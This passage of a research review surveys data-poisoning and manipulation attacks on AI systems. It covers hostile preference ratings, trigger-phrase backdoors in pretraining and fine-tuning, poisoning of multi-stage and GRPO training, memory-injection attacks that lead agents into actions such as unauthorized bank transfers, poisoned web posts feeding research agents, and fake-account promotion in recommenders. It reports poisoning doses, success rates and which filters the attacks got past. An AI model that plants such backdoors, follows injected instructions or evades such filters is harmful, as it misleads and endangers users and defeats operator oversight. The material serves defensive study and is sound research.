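For the main experiments, the researchers built sets of 2,000 rated answers, each with 200 hostile ones and 1,800 from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr on these sets with KTO, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, and then asked it questions without the contrived prompt. The three targets were an invented animal, false financial news, and code that switches off a security check on web connections.

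| Target of the attack | Multiple-choice tests | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | False claim chosen in 5% before, 51% to 65% after | Model returned to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Model returned to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% comes from the stronger version of the attack and the 51% from the basic one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who tested a new checkpoint only on standard benchmarks would have noticed nothing wrong. Training took less than an hour on one processor.

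### What the ratings did not change

A multiple-choice test shows the model the false claim as one of the options. Real users mostly ask open questions, and the attack on facts largely failed when the model was tested with those. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 40% were hostile, for a maximum of 2,000 hostile ratings. The model still described the animal and the financial news as it had before training. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

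Much of this failure comes from limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings. When the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, 200 of them in a set of 2,000 were enough to produce the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can evidently teach a model a new falsehood, but users have trouble doing so because they can reach the model only through contrived prompts, and what the model learns only partly carries over to other prompts.

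Insecure code was much easier to induce. After 200 hostile ratings, the model produced it in 60% of open-ended answers. The model already knew how to write both safe and unsafe code, so the ratings only had to make it favor the unsafe version. This suggests that hostile users can strengthen a bad habit much faster than they can plant a new belief. Models also already have habits of flattery and compliance with harmful requests, but Hillel and colleagues did not test these.

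The attack was also much weaker under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. With the same data, the invented claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 51% and 65% seen with KTO.

One possible explanation is that training can meet the DPO objective by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one likely. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that after DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, models favoured the hostile response in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

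However, DPO is not safe in general. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, made a small model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Reversing the preferred and rejected answers in 2% of the DPO pairs was enough for a 100% success rate. Unlike Hillel and colleagues' attacker, theirs could edit the dataset directly and had a trigger phrase that gave the model an easy cue to learn.

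Their experiments also leave out most of what a company does between collecting a rating and training on it. The researchers assembled the hostile ratings themselves from a few templates and didn't filter out spam or duplicates. A filter for near-identical prompts, like Meta's, might have caught many of them. Each model also went through only one training run, so the results don't show whether the effect would grow or fade over repeated updates.

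### Whether the dose or the share decides

The running-average model predicts that an attack's success depends on the attacker share, but Hillel and colleagues found that it depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings. For the false financial news, 100 hostile ratings had a statistically significant effect. When they diluted the hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, a ratio of 1 to 100, the language model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before training.

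The largest experiments on this question concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web and other sources. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and more text for the larger models. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Their trigger made the model write gibberish.

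The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, and did not work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the largest model should have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. The backdoors also began to work at similar stages of training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

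Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

In the fine-tuning data, the researchers included one clean example of a refused harmful request for every poisoned example, and increased only the unrelated, harmless data. Attackers therefore always supplied half of the examples about harmful requests. Hillel and colleagues' ordinary ratings likewise came from a general dataset that had little to do with the false claims. Neither group tested what happens when honest users supply increasing amounts of data on the topic under attack, so their results may not extend to that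 case.

Earlier work suggested that the share of hostile feedback matters. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a hostile annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices and then used it to train chatbots with 7 and 13 billion weights.

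Only 212 hostile examples, or 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the secret word from 73% to about 43%. But the chatbot itself became harmful only when about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 examples, was hostile. A corrupted reward model can reward only the answers that the chatbot writes, and a well-behaved chatbot seldom writes harmful ones. With fewer poisoned prompts, the chatbot probably had too few chances to write a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

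Rando and Tramèr also trained a chatbot for two passes over data that was 3% hostile. The attack worked, but less well than a single pass at 5%, although the chatbot saw more hostile prompts in total. They concluded that the share of hostile prompts matters more than the number. The evidence for this is thin, because the second pass only repeated the same prompts. Their dataset also had a fixed size, so the number of distinct hostile prompts always rose with their share.

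*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026), a fine-tuning experiment, found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples determined the outcome in that setting. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), another fine-tuning experiment, found that clean data can make an attack stronger.

Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user with a certain name. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned the original name and in none of the others.

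Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists alone do not reveal whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The ordinary lists show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the cue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

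Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 3\%$, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, $L$ is 25%. More clean data can't raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment.

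A suspicious batch can look harmless when an operator tests it alone and still do damage in the full training set. This result comes from fine-tuning on written examples, but nobody has shown it for user ratings.

Many of these findings would make sense if an attack's success depended on the attacker's share of the data on the attacked topic, rather than of all the data. A secret trigger appears in no honest data, so the attacker supplies every example that contains it. The outcome then depends only on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found. Draganov and colleagues' main attack instead used no trigger and gave the model a general fondness for a target such as Catholicism, so every clean example could counteract it.

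Two more results support this reading. Rando and Tramèr's attack worked with 3% hostile data when all of it concerned one topic, murder, although it generalised poorly to other topics. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which a model picked up a hidden preference from another model's output, without a trigger. When a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model instead, the transfer almost stopped. But this reading doesn't explain why Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists had no effect on their own, even though the attacker's share was 100%.

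The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can vary widely, even within one setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a steep threshold in fine-tuning, with the average success rate rising from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports an average success rate of 39% across 12 models with 10 poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the same poisoned data succeeded at one learning rate but failed at another that differed by a factor of two. An operator therefore can't take a safe number of hostile ratings from the literature, because it depends on the operator's own training settings.

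*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds examples to a fixed preference dataset may need to add many. The proof does not settle how fast hostile users can change a deployed system.

The speed of an attack depends heavily on whether its effect is set by the number of hostile ratings or by their share of the total. If the operator trains on a million ratings, the 20 accounts that leave ten ratings a day each could need very different amounts of time. If 200 hostile ratings are enough whatever the total, the group needs one day. If it needs 5% of the total, it has to supply 50,000 ratings, which takes 250 days. A growing user base gives a lot of protection, but only in the second case. An obscure topic is probably closer to the first case and a popular one to the second.

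### Several rounds of training

Few experiments, if any, seem to have had hostile users rate each new version of a language model over several updates. Two 2026 papers study repeated feedback but don't retrain a language model. *The Like Trap* (2026) follows a simulated recommender feed over 400 rounds, and *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) poisons the feedback that an agent uses to revise its own written skills.

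The closest thing to a round-by-round measurement comes from an older paper, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), in which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable light. They added 3,500 hostile pairs to one preference dataset (1% of the original data) and 2,000 to another (about 5%). They also added hostile answers to the examples of good responses that the model learned from first.

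Training then went through three rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the poisoned reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the selected answers. In most cases a single round could double how often the model produced the mentions the attacker wanted. An attack counted as successful if these mentions showed a rising trend and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. Favourable mentions spread fastest, and in 10 of the 12 favourable cases they appeared in at least 95% of answers. In five attacks, all seeking unfavourable mentions, the rate stayed at 3% or below.

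Picking the best of 32 answers explains how the effect can grow so quickly. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers contain the mention and the reward model always prefers those, the winner contains it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

The formula gives 28% for $p = 1\%$ and 83% for $p = 5.3\%$. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack always succeeded when the model made the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. Real reward models are less consistent than the formula assumes, so growth is usually slower.

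The hostile data entered only once, before the first round. Later rounds strengthened its effect because the same poisoned reward model chose the top answers each time. In a product built this way, drift could continue after the attackers had stopped. A clean reward model seldom chose the hostile answers until they made up most of the language model's output. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest training the reward model on data from a trusted or separate source.

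Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued the clean training for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate of weakening depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training.

Sanderson and colleagues saw a faster decline when the clean data came from a different stage of training. They planted a backdoor in the first stage of fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good responses. Clean preference tuning then cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether they used DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. An operator who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

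But the backdoor came back when the second stage also contained hostile data. Poisoning about 22 examples in the first stage and 1% of the pairs in the DPO stage gave a 100% success rate on a small model. Poisoning the same total percentage in the DPO stage alone gave 93% and took more training steps to reach a high rate. The difference between poisoning one stage and both was larger for PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but on the larger models it revived a backdoor from the first stage. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, resisted even the combined attack.

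The backdoor was harder to revive when Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO training between the poisoned first stage and a poisoned PPO stage, and it mostly stayed suppressed. These stages were three kinds of training within one pipeline, not three product updates, so they are only loosely comparable to updates of a deployed chatbot. Still, the results suggest that small, regular hostile contributions could add up across updates even if each batch looks harmless when tested alone, and that long clean periods would counteract them.

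Once an attack is strong, extra passes over the same data seem to add little. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained an image-and-text model for five passes on data with 8% poisoned pairs. On two of the three tasks, the attack was strong by the second pass and stayed about as strong through the fifth.

### Fast drift among training partners

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, measured drift step by step. They studied a form of reinforcement learning in which each participant runs its own copy of a model to answer maths or coding problems, and all the participants then train their copies on the pooled answers. The attackers were training partners who could write hostile answers word for word. A chatbot's users can't do that, so the speeds they measured are probably well above what hostile ratings could achieve.

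The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the method gives the answer an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Suppose 6 of 12 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$. Training makes every word of a correct answer more likely, including words irrelevant to the solution. An attacker can therefore insert an unrelated phrase into a correct solution, and the models learn the phrase along with the mathematics.

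In the main experiments, one participant in four was hostile, and the models had 1.5 billion weights. Within 20 iterations, the attackers could affect more than 60% of the honest participants' outputs. The success rate for inserting a phrase reached nearly 100% after 40 to 50 iterations. The rate for teaching the models that 2 + 2 = 5 levelled off at around 90%, and getting them to import an attacker's code library succeeded in just over half of the outputs. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which makes a model more expensive to run.

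Each iteration used 32 problems with 12 answers apiece, or 384 answers, of which about 96 were hostile. The 20 iterations contained roughly 1,900 hostile answers, and 40 to 50 iterations contained 3,800 to 4,800. Both totals are far larger than the few hundred examples in the experiments on backdoors and ratings. Each iteration is a single training step, so all 50 could fit within one product update, and users would then see the whole change at once.

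The effect of lowering the hostile share depended on how the participants divided the work. When all of them answered the same problems, the attack failed at very low hostile shares. When each participant chose its own problems and wrote all the answers to them, lowering the share made little difference, because the attacker still controlled every answer to the problems it had picked. This again suggests that the attacker's share of the relevant data matters more than its overall share.

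Blagoev and colleagues tested two filters. The first checks whether each word or word fragment in an answer is among the shared model's 50 most likely choices at that point. It stopped the inserted phrase and the hostile code library with few side effects, but it works only if all participants have the same model. It missed the false sum, probably because "5" is a plausible continuation, and it missed the overlong answers, which the model itself had generated.

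The second filter uses a separate language model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge whether each answer is correct and free of malicious content, and gives no reward to answers that fail. This blocked the inserted phrase and the code library completely. The false sum still spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it, and the overlong answers again got past the filter. The judge also rejected about a quarter of a sample of honest, high-quality solutions. When it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions but also 86% of those with the inserted phrase.

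## Experiments on systems that change without retraining

Text planted in an agent's memory or on a public web page can affect the model as early as the next session or search, because the model reads it while answering. A hostile rating has no effect until the operator trains a new checkpoint on it.

### How an agent writes and reads its memory

Most memory systems follow a simple cycle, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe in two steps:

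$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = R(M_t, x_{t+1}).$$

When session $t$ ends, the update rule $U$ combines the session's record $s_t$ with the existing memory $M_{t-1}$. Before the next session, the retrieval rule $R$ uses the new request $x_{t+1}$ to select relevant memories $c_{t+1}$, which the agent reads along with the request. A planted memory can therefore influence the next session if $U$ keeps it, $R$ selects it and the model acts on it.

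Text often changes when an agent saves it to memory. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a document with instructions to use a temporary payment procedure until 30 June. If the agent saves the payment details but not the date, it may send money to the wrong account in July.

When several users share a memory store, one user's input can cause errors for the others even when nobody is hostile. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one user tell a hospital-records agent that "last year" meant the past 12 months. The agent then applied that meaning for a later user who meant the calendar year. Across three datasets, such harmless remarks changed 57% to 71% of later answers. The researchers chose later questions that related to the remarks, so the rate for all questions would be much lower. Rewriting entries to remove personal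 conventions before storing them cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system. On one of the hospital datasets, where the memory also held program code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%.

### Planting memories with ordinary queries

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. The agents stored past queries with their own reasoning, and retrieved the three to five most similar records as worked examples for each new query. The attacker's queries led an agent to write false reasoning into its own memory, for instance that one patient's data was now under another patient's number. When a later user asked about the first patient, the agent followed the stored example and looked up the wrong patient.

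The researchers attacked a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a false record, and 76.8% of later queries about the target produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

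Dong and colleagues did not time the attack, but the number of messages suggests roughly how long it would take. The attacker sent each query in several successively shorter versions, for a total of perhaps 60 to 90 messages per target. At one message a minute, that would take an hour to an hour and a half, and the attacker would not have to wait for a training run.

None of the harmless queries concerned the patient or product under attack, so the attacker supplied nearly every relevant record. Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 still cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one hospital dataset, where questions about different patients look very similar. The success rate stayed above 80% on the other hospital dataset and in the shopping test.

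Legitimate records about the target offer much better protection. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent with two attack queries. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%. Doubling the number of attack queries made no significant difference.

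That test covered one pair of patients and one question, and the agent retrieved records by similarity of spelling rather than meaning. But the result fits the fine-tuning experiments, where the attacker's share of the data on a topic seemed to matter more than the attacker's share of all the data. A new system, or an obscure topic in an old one, is probably the easiest target.

MINJA also depends on a memory that all users share, and the experiments can't show how common that is on live platforms. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of sharing, but it lets OpenAI train on a user's content, which is a different feedback path, and does not put one user's memories into another's account. GitHub's Copilot does share facts among the people working on a repository, though an outsider would first need access. *Learning from Others, Acting for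 You* (2026) proposes sharing useful experience between users while keeping their preferences separate, but its experiments use public benchmarks, not a live service. Sharing can also happen by mistake. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where searches of a pooled store returned another user's entries.

### How long a planted memory stays active

*MemoryDojo* tracks a planted instruction across many sessions. The attacker puts the instruction in something the agent reads through a tool, such as an email or a document, and never talks to the agent directly. The instruction appears once, usually in the first session, and the agent then works on ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The researchers counted how often the agent later did what the attacker wanted, such as making a small bank transfer.

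The first set of tests had 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, and each sequence stayed within one kind of work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and was tested with each of five open-source memory systems. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, a simple instruction led to at least one hostile action in a later session. After another model had refined the instruction's wording in a separate practice environment, this happened in 30% to 71% of runs.

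Four of the five systems stored at least part of the refined instruction in more than 95% of runs. One of them, Graphiti, retrieved it in only 31% of later sessions, because it returns short facts extracted from a session, and these often leave the instruction out. Even when agents retrieved the instruction, they frequently failed to follow it.

The earliest possible effect comes one session after the planting. The paper does not report how many sessions usually passed before the first hostile action, but it does compare early and late sessions, using 31 sequences of 5 to 60 sessions that mixed all four kinds of work. With four of the memory systems, hostile actions were more common in the first ten sessions after the planting than they were after more than 30 sessions. With the fifth, Letta, they stayed at about 15% of tasks throughout. Letta includes a block of core memory in the model's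 input at every session, so an instruction that gets into this block doesn't have to be retrieved from among other memories.

The researchers then repeated the mixed sequences with a memory that already held about 48 harmless conversations:

| Memory system | Later tasks with a hostile action: empty memory | Later tasks: filled memory | Runs with at least one: empty memory | Runs: filled memory |
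|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

The figures per run are much higher than those per task because an average run had about 21 later tasks, and one hostile action was enough for the run to count. Letta went from the highest rate per task to zero. Its existing memories probably affected what it promoted to the core block, and it retrieved the instruction in 8% of later sessions instead of 56%.

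*MemPoison* (2026) tested another attack over 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation. The attack's success rate stayed high while the memory systems summarised, updated and discarded entries.

Sessions and rounds don't translate directly into days. For someone who uses an agent three times a day, 30 sessions take ten days, while an automated agent might finish them in an hour. An expiry date, such as the 28 days on Copilot's memories, limits how many days the effect can last, unless the agent has written fresh copies in the meantime. Each MemoryDojo run has a single memory and no second user, so the persistence figures apply to drift only where other people's agents read from the same store.

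### Public posts that research agents retrieve

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first released in May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that these searches often lead to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on. They tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. One YouTube video came up for 11 questions comparing products.

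The researchers then tested whether a sentence promoting an invented product or business could get from such a page into the agents' reports. Their software added about 13 words to one page's search result before the agent read it. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing online.

The search returned that page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. The overall success rate is the product of the two, so for STORM it is $0.76 \times 0.49$, or 37%. The rate ranged from 22% to 37% across the three systems, and from 33% to 46% when three pages were altered instead of one. Results varied widely by topic. Once the agents had seen the text, 45% to 100% of reports mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service, but at most 30% mentioned an invented cryptocurrency.

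The 13-word result depends on the search engine including the new sentence in its short preview of the page, and a new comment at the bottom of a long thread might not appear there. In a harder test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, on up to three pages per topic. These words made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of the reports mentioned the invented name. The researchers had also chosen the pages from the agents' own search records. An outsider would have to guess the pages from ordinary searches and would probably pick the wrong ones more often.

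The attack succeeded less often on a broader set of questions. Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. They added this test after moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported real attempts of this kind.

The researchers didn't measure the delay between posting and effect, because their software inserted the text instantly. A real post has to stay up until a search engine indexes it, and they didn't test how many posts moderators would leave up that long. They also didn't attack commercial systems. Gemini Deep Research took 12% of its citations from sites with user posts, so it is plausibly exposed to the attack, while OpenAI Deep Research took only 0.4%.

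*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a BBC journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on a personal website about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the effect was so fast that it almost certainly came from web search, not training. The article described a championship that doesn't exist, so there were probably no honest pages to contradict it. Far more pages would contradict a false claim about a well-known product.

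### What removes the effect

Deleting a planted post should stop it from affecting new reports. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, no report mentioned an invented name unless the search had returned the altered text. However, a search engine may keep showing an old preview for a while after the page changes, and deleting the post doesn't change reports that users have already received.

An operator usually can't delete a post on someone else's site, but can block the site. Blocking eight sites with user posts lowered the quality scores of Co-STORM's reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that these scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand advice.

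Deleting a memory is less simple because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record can carry the instruction into later sessions. With the refined instructions in *MemoryDojo*, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved the planted content retrieved such a record, with or without the original entry. Deleting only the original entry would have left these records in place, though the benchmark did not test removal.

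Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could repair their own memory, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. After planting a false memory, they asked the agent in general terms to repair its memory, without saying which entry was wrong. The agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86% of cases. They achieved full repair, which also required keeping every legitimate memory they were supposed to preserve, in only 56% of cases. Results varied widely even with the same memory system and model. With A-MEM as the memory system and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, full repair succeeded in 88% of cases under one agent framework and 21% under another. An operator who has kept a clean copy of the memory store can restore it instead, but loses anything users have added since.

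Hostile entries are also hard to find without knowing what the attack looks like. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to screen queries for MINJA. With an instruction tailored to the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital dataset, but none of the 135 against the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping-agent attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital dataset.

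An operator can't reverse drift in a model's weights by deleting an entry, because training blends the influence of each rating with that of every other example. The operator has to restore an earlier checkpoint or retrain without the hostile data. Further training on clean data may weaken the effect, but it did so slowly in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Planted memories can also affect the weights if the operator trains on conversations in which an agent followed them, and deleting the memories afterwards will not undo what the model learned.

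## Recommenders and rankings under coordinated accounts

A single fake click barely changes a recommender's output, unlike a planted sentence, which can mislead an agent on its own. A group that wants to push an item up a ranking usually needs many clicks or votes, and often many accounts to send them from. How fast it succeeds depends on how quickly it can produce the clicks or votes and on how often the ranking updates.

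### A simulated feedback loop

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated a recommender that learned from ordinary users and a coordinated group at the same time. The main experiments ran for 30 steps with 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which the group promoted. In each step, the group interacted with its promoted items and the recommender updated. Every ordinary user then got a list of ten items and reacted to some of them, and the recommender updated again.

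The researchers measured the share of places in ordinary users' lists that went to promoted items. They then subtracted the share in a run with the same users and items but no attack. The difference, or lift, leaves out promoted items that would have appeared anyway. A lift of 0.1 means promoted items took an average of one extra place in each ten-item list.

| Data behind the simulation | Random ranking | Popularity ranking | Feedback ranking |
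|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks (MIND) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music listening (LastFM) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

Popularity ranking orders items by the activity they have attracted. Feedback ranking also uses each user's interests, the behaviour of similar users, and how new and good an item is. Random ranking uses none of this information, so fake activity can't affect it.

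The group interacted with its items 1,120 times over the 30 steps, or about 37 times per step. With popularity ranking on the music data, these interactions produced up to 28,000 extra appearances in users' lists, or about 25 per fake interaction.

How a recommender learns also makes a large difference to the lift. Li and colleagues tried two forms of matrix factorisation, which scores items using only embedding tables. On the music data, the lift was 0.259 for the standard form and 0.015 for a form that learns to rank the items a user has chosen above the rest.

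Raising the number of users on the music data from 200 to 1,000 without enlarging the attack reduced the lift under both popularity and feedback ranking. Ordinary activity diluted this attack, but extra unrelated data gave little protection in several of the language-model experiments.

The paper reports only totals for whole runs, but these still limit how long the attack can have taken to work. The lift can't exceed 1 in any step, so an average of 0.47 over 30 steps means that the attack had begun to work by step 16 at the latest. A separate three-step test on the news data produced a lift of 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. A language model judged how some of the users in that test would react, so it isn't fully comparable with the main experiment. Still, it suggests that the lift of 0.084 on the news data took more than three steps to build up.

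### A threshold in a trained graph model

Li and colleagues also tested LightGCN, a trained model that represents users and items as a network and infers a user's interests from their neighbours. The attackers promoted one film at a time by adding fake profiles that each linked it to 20 popular films. These links connected the promoted film to real users who liked those popular films. Fake profiles without the popular films had almost no effect.

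Across nine films, the lift was essentially zero with up to 15% fake profiles and at most about 0.002 with 20%. It jumped to about 0.035 with 25% and stayed near that level with 30%. A film can take only one place in each list, so if the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, a lift of 0.035 means the film appeared in about a third of them.

A smaller test with one film shows why the effect can appear so suddenly. With 5% fake profiles, the film climbed about 1,250 places in the ranking but did not reach any user's top 20. It reached the top 20 for 5% of users with 10% fake profiles, and for 97% of users with 20% fake profiles, although it had climbed only another 165 places. An alarm that monitored only users' top 20 lists would have missed nearly 90% of the climb.

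These thresholds come from five repetitions with one type of fake profile and one retraining schedule, so they don't show that a real platform is safe below 15%.

### Ranking defences and their cost

The most promising defence in CoSimRec lowered the scores of items whose interactions arrived in synchronised bursts. It reduced the promoted items' share of places on all three datasets, under both popularity and feedback ranking. In the weakest case, the reduction could have been as small as 8%, given the statistical uncertainty.

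Other defences were less reliable. Lowering the scores of all popular items gave erratic results, partly because it also affected items that were popular for honest reasons. Making lists more varied, or penalising items with similar content, often failed to help and sometimes gave promoted items more places in the lists.

A penalty on items with low credibility removed more than 98% of the promoted items' share in several cases, but it relied on risk labels from the simulator, which a real operator wouldn't have. The penalty on synchronised activity also assumed that the system could detect such activity without error. Fans of a band or supporters of a political cause often act together, so Li and colleagues suggest using the signal to slow items down or send them for review, not to suppress them automatically.

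Li and colleagues chose the change in click rate to measure the harm each defence does, but they give no figures for it. An operator therefore can't learn from the experiments how many honest recommendations a defence would spoil for each promoted item it removed.

### Promotion with a handful of accounts

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promoted items with far fewer fake accounts. These made up 0.05% or 0.1% of the users in the data the attacker worked from, or between 1 and 15 accounts in the four public datasets used.

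The attack uses a second item, the trigger, which is easier to promote than the target. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on part of the platform's data and uses it to find an item that a few fake profiles could push towards the targeted users. The attacker then puts the trigger and the target together in the fake profiles and uses the substitute to tune the rest of each profile. The real recommender learns to associate the two items, so promoting the trigger also helps promote the target.

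In a test on Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts got the target book into the top-20 lists of 1.14% of the targeted users, and five accounts got it into the lists of 0.38%. An earlier fake-profile attack with the same number of accounts reached none of them. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that about 1,050 users were targeted. If so, the ten accounts reached about 12 people and the five reached four.

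Those users had similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues targeted randomly chosen users instead, the rates fell to 0.40% and 0.01%. On the MovieLens film data, the target already appeared in over 5% of lists, and the attack added about one percentage point or less in most tests. Two measurements without an attack differed by about half a point, so some of these gains may be noise.

Choosing the best trigger took 3.4 hours when the attacker considered all 20,679 books. Considering only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect. The attack works after the recommender's next retraining. Mao and colleagues ran it offline and did not measure how long it would take on a real platform.

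### Why the two simulations disagree

One attack needed 25% fake profiles and the other 0.1%, but most of this gap comes from what counts as success. In the Amazon test, the target took one of 20 places in 1.14% of the lists, so its share of all places was

$$\frac{0.0114}{20} = 0.00057.$$

CoSimRec's measure would show almost no effect here. Its graph model had a lift of at most 0.002 even with 20% fake profiles, which Li and colleagues call small. The attack with 25% fake profiles took roughly 60 times as large a share of places.

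The attack's design also matters. Mao and colleagues tuned each profile to the targeted users, while CoSimRec's fake profiles followed a fixed procedure. The earlier attack that failed with ten accounts shows that a small group needs a good design.

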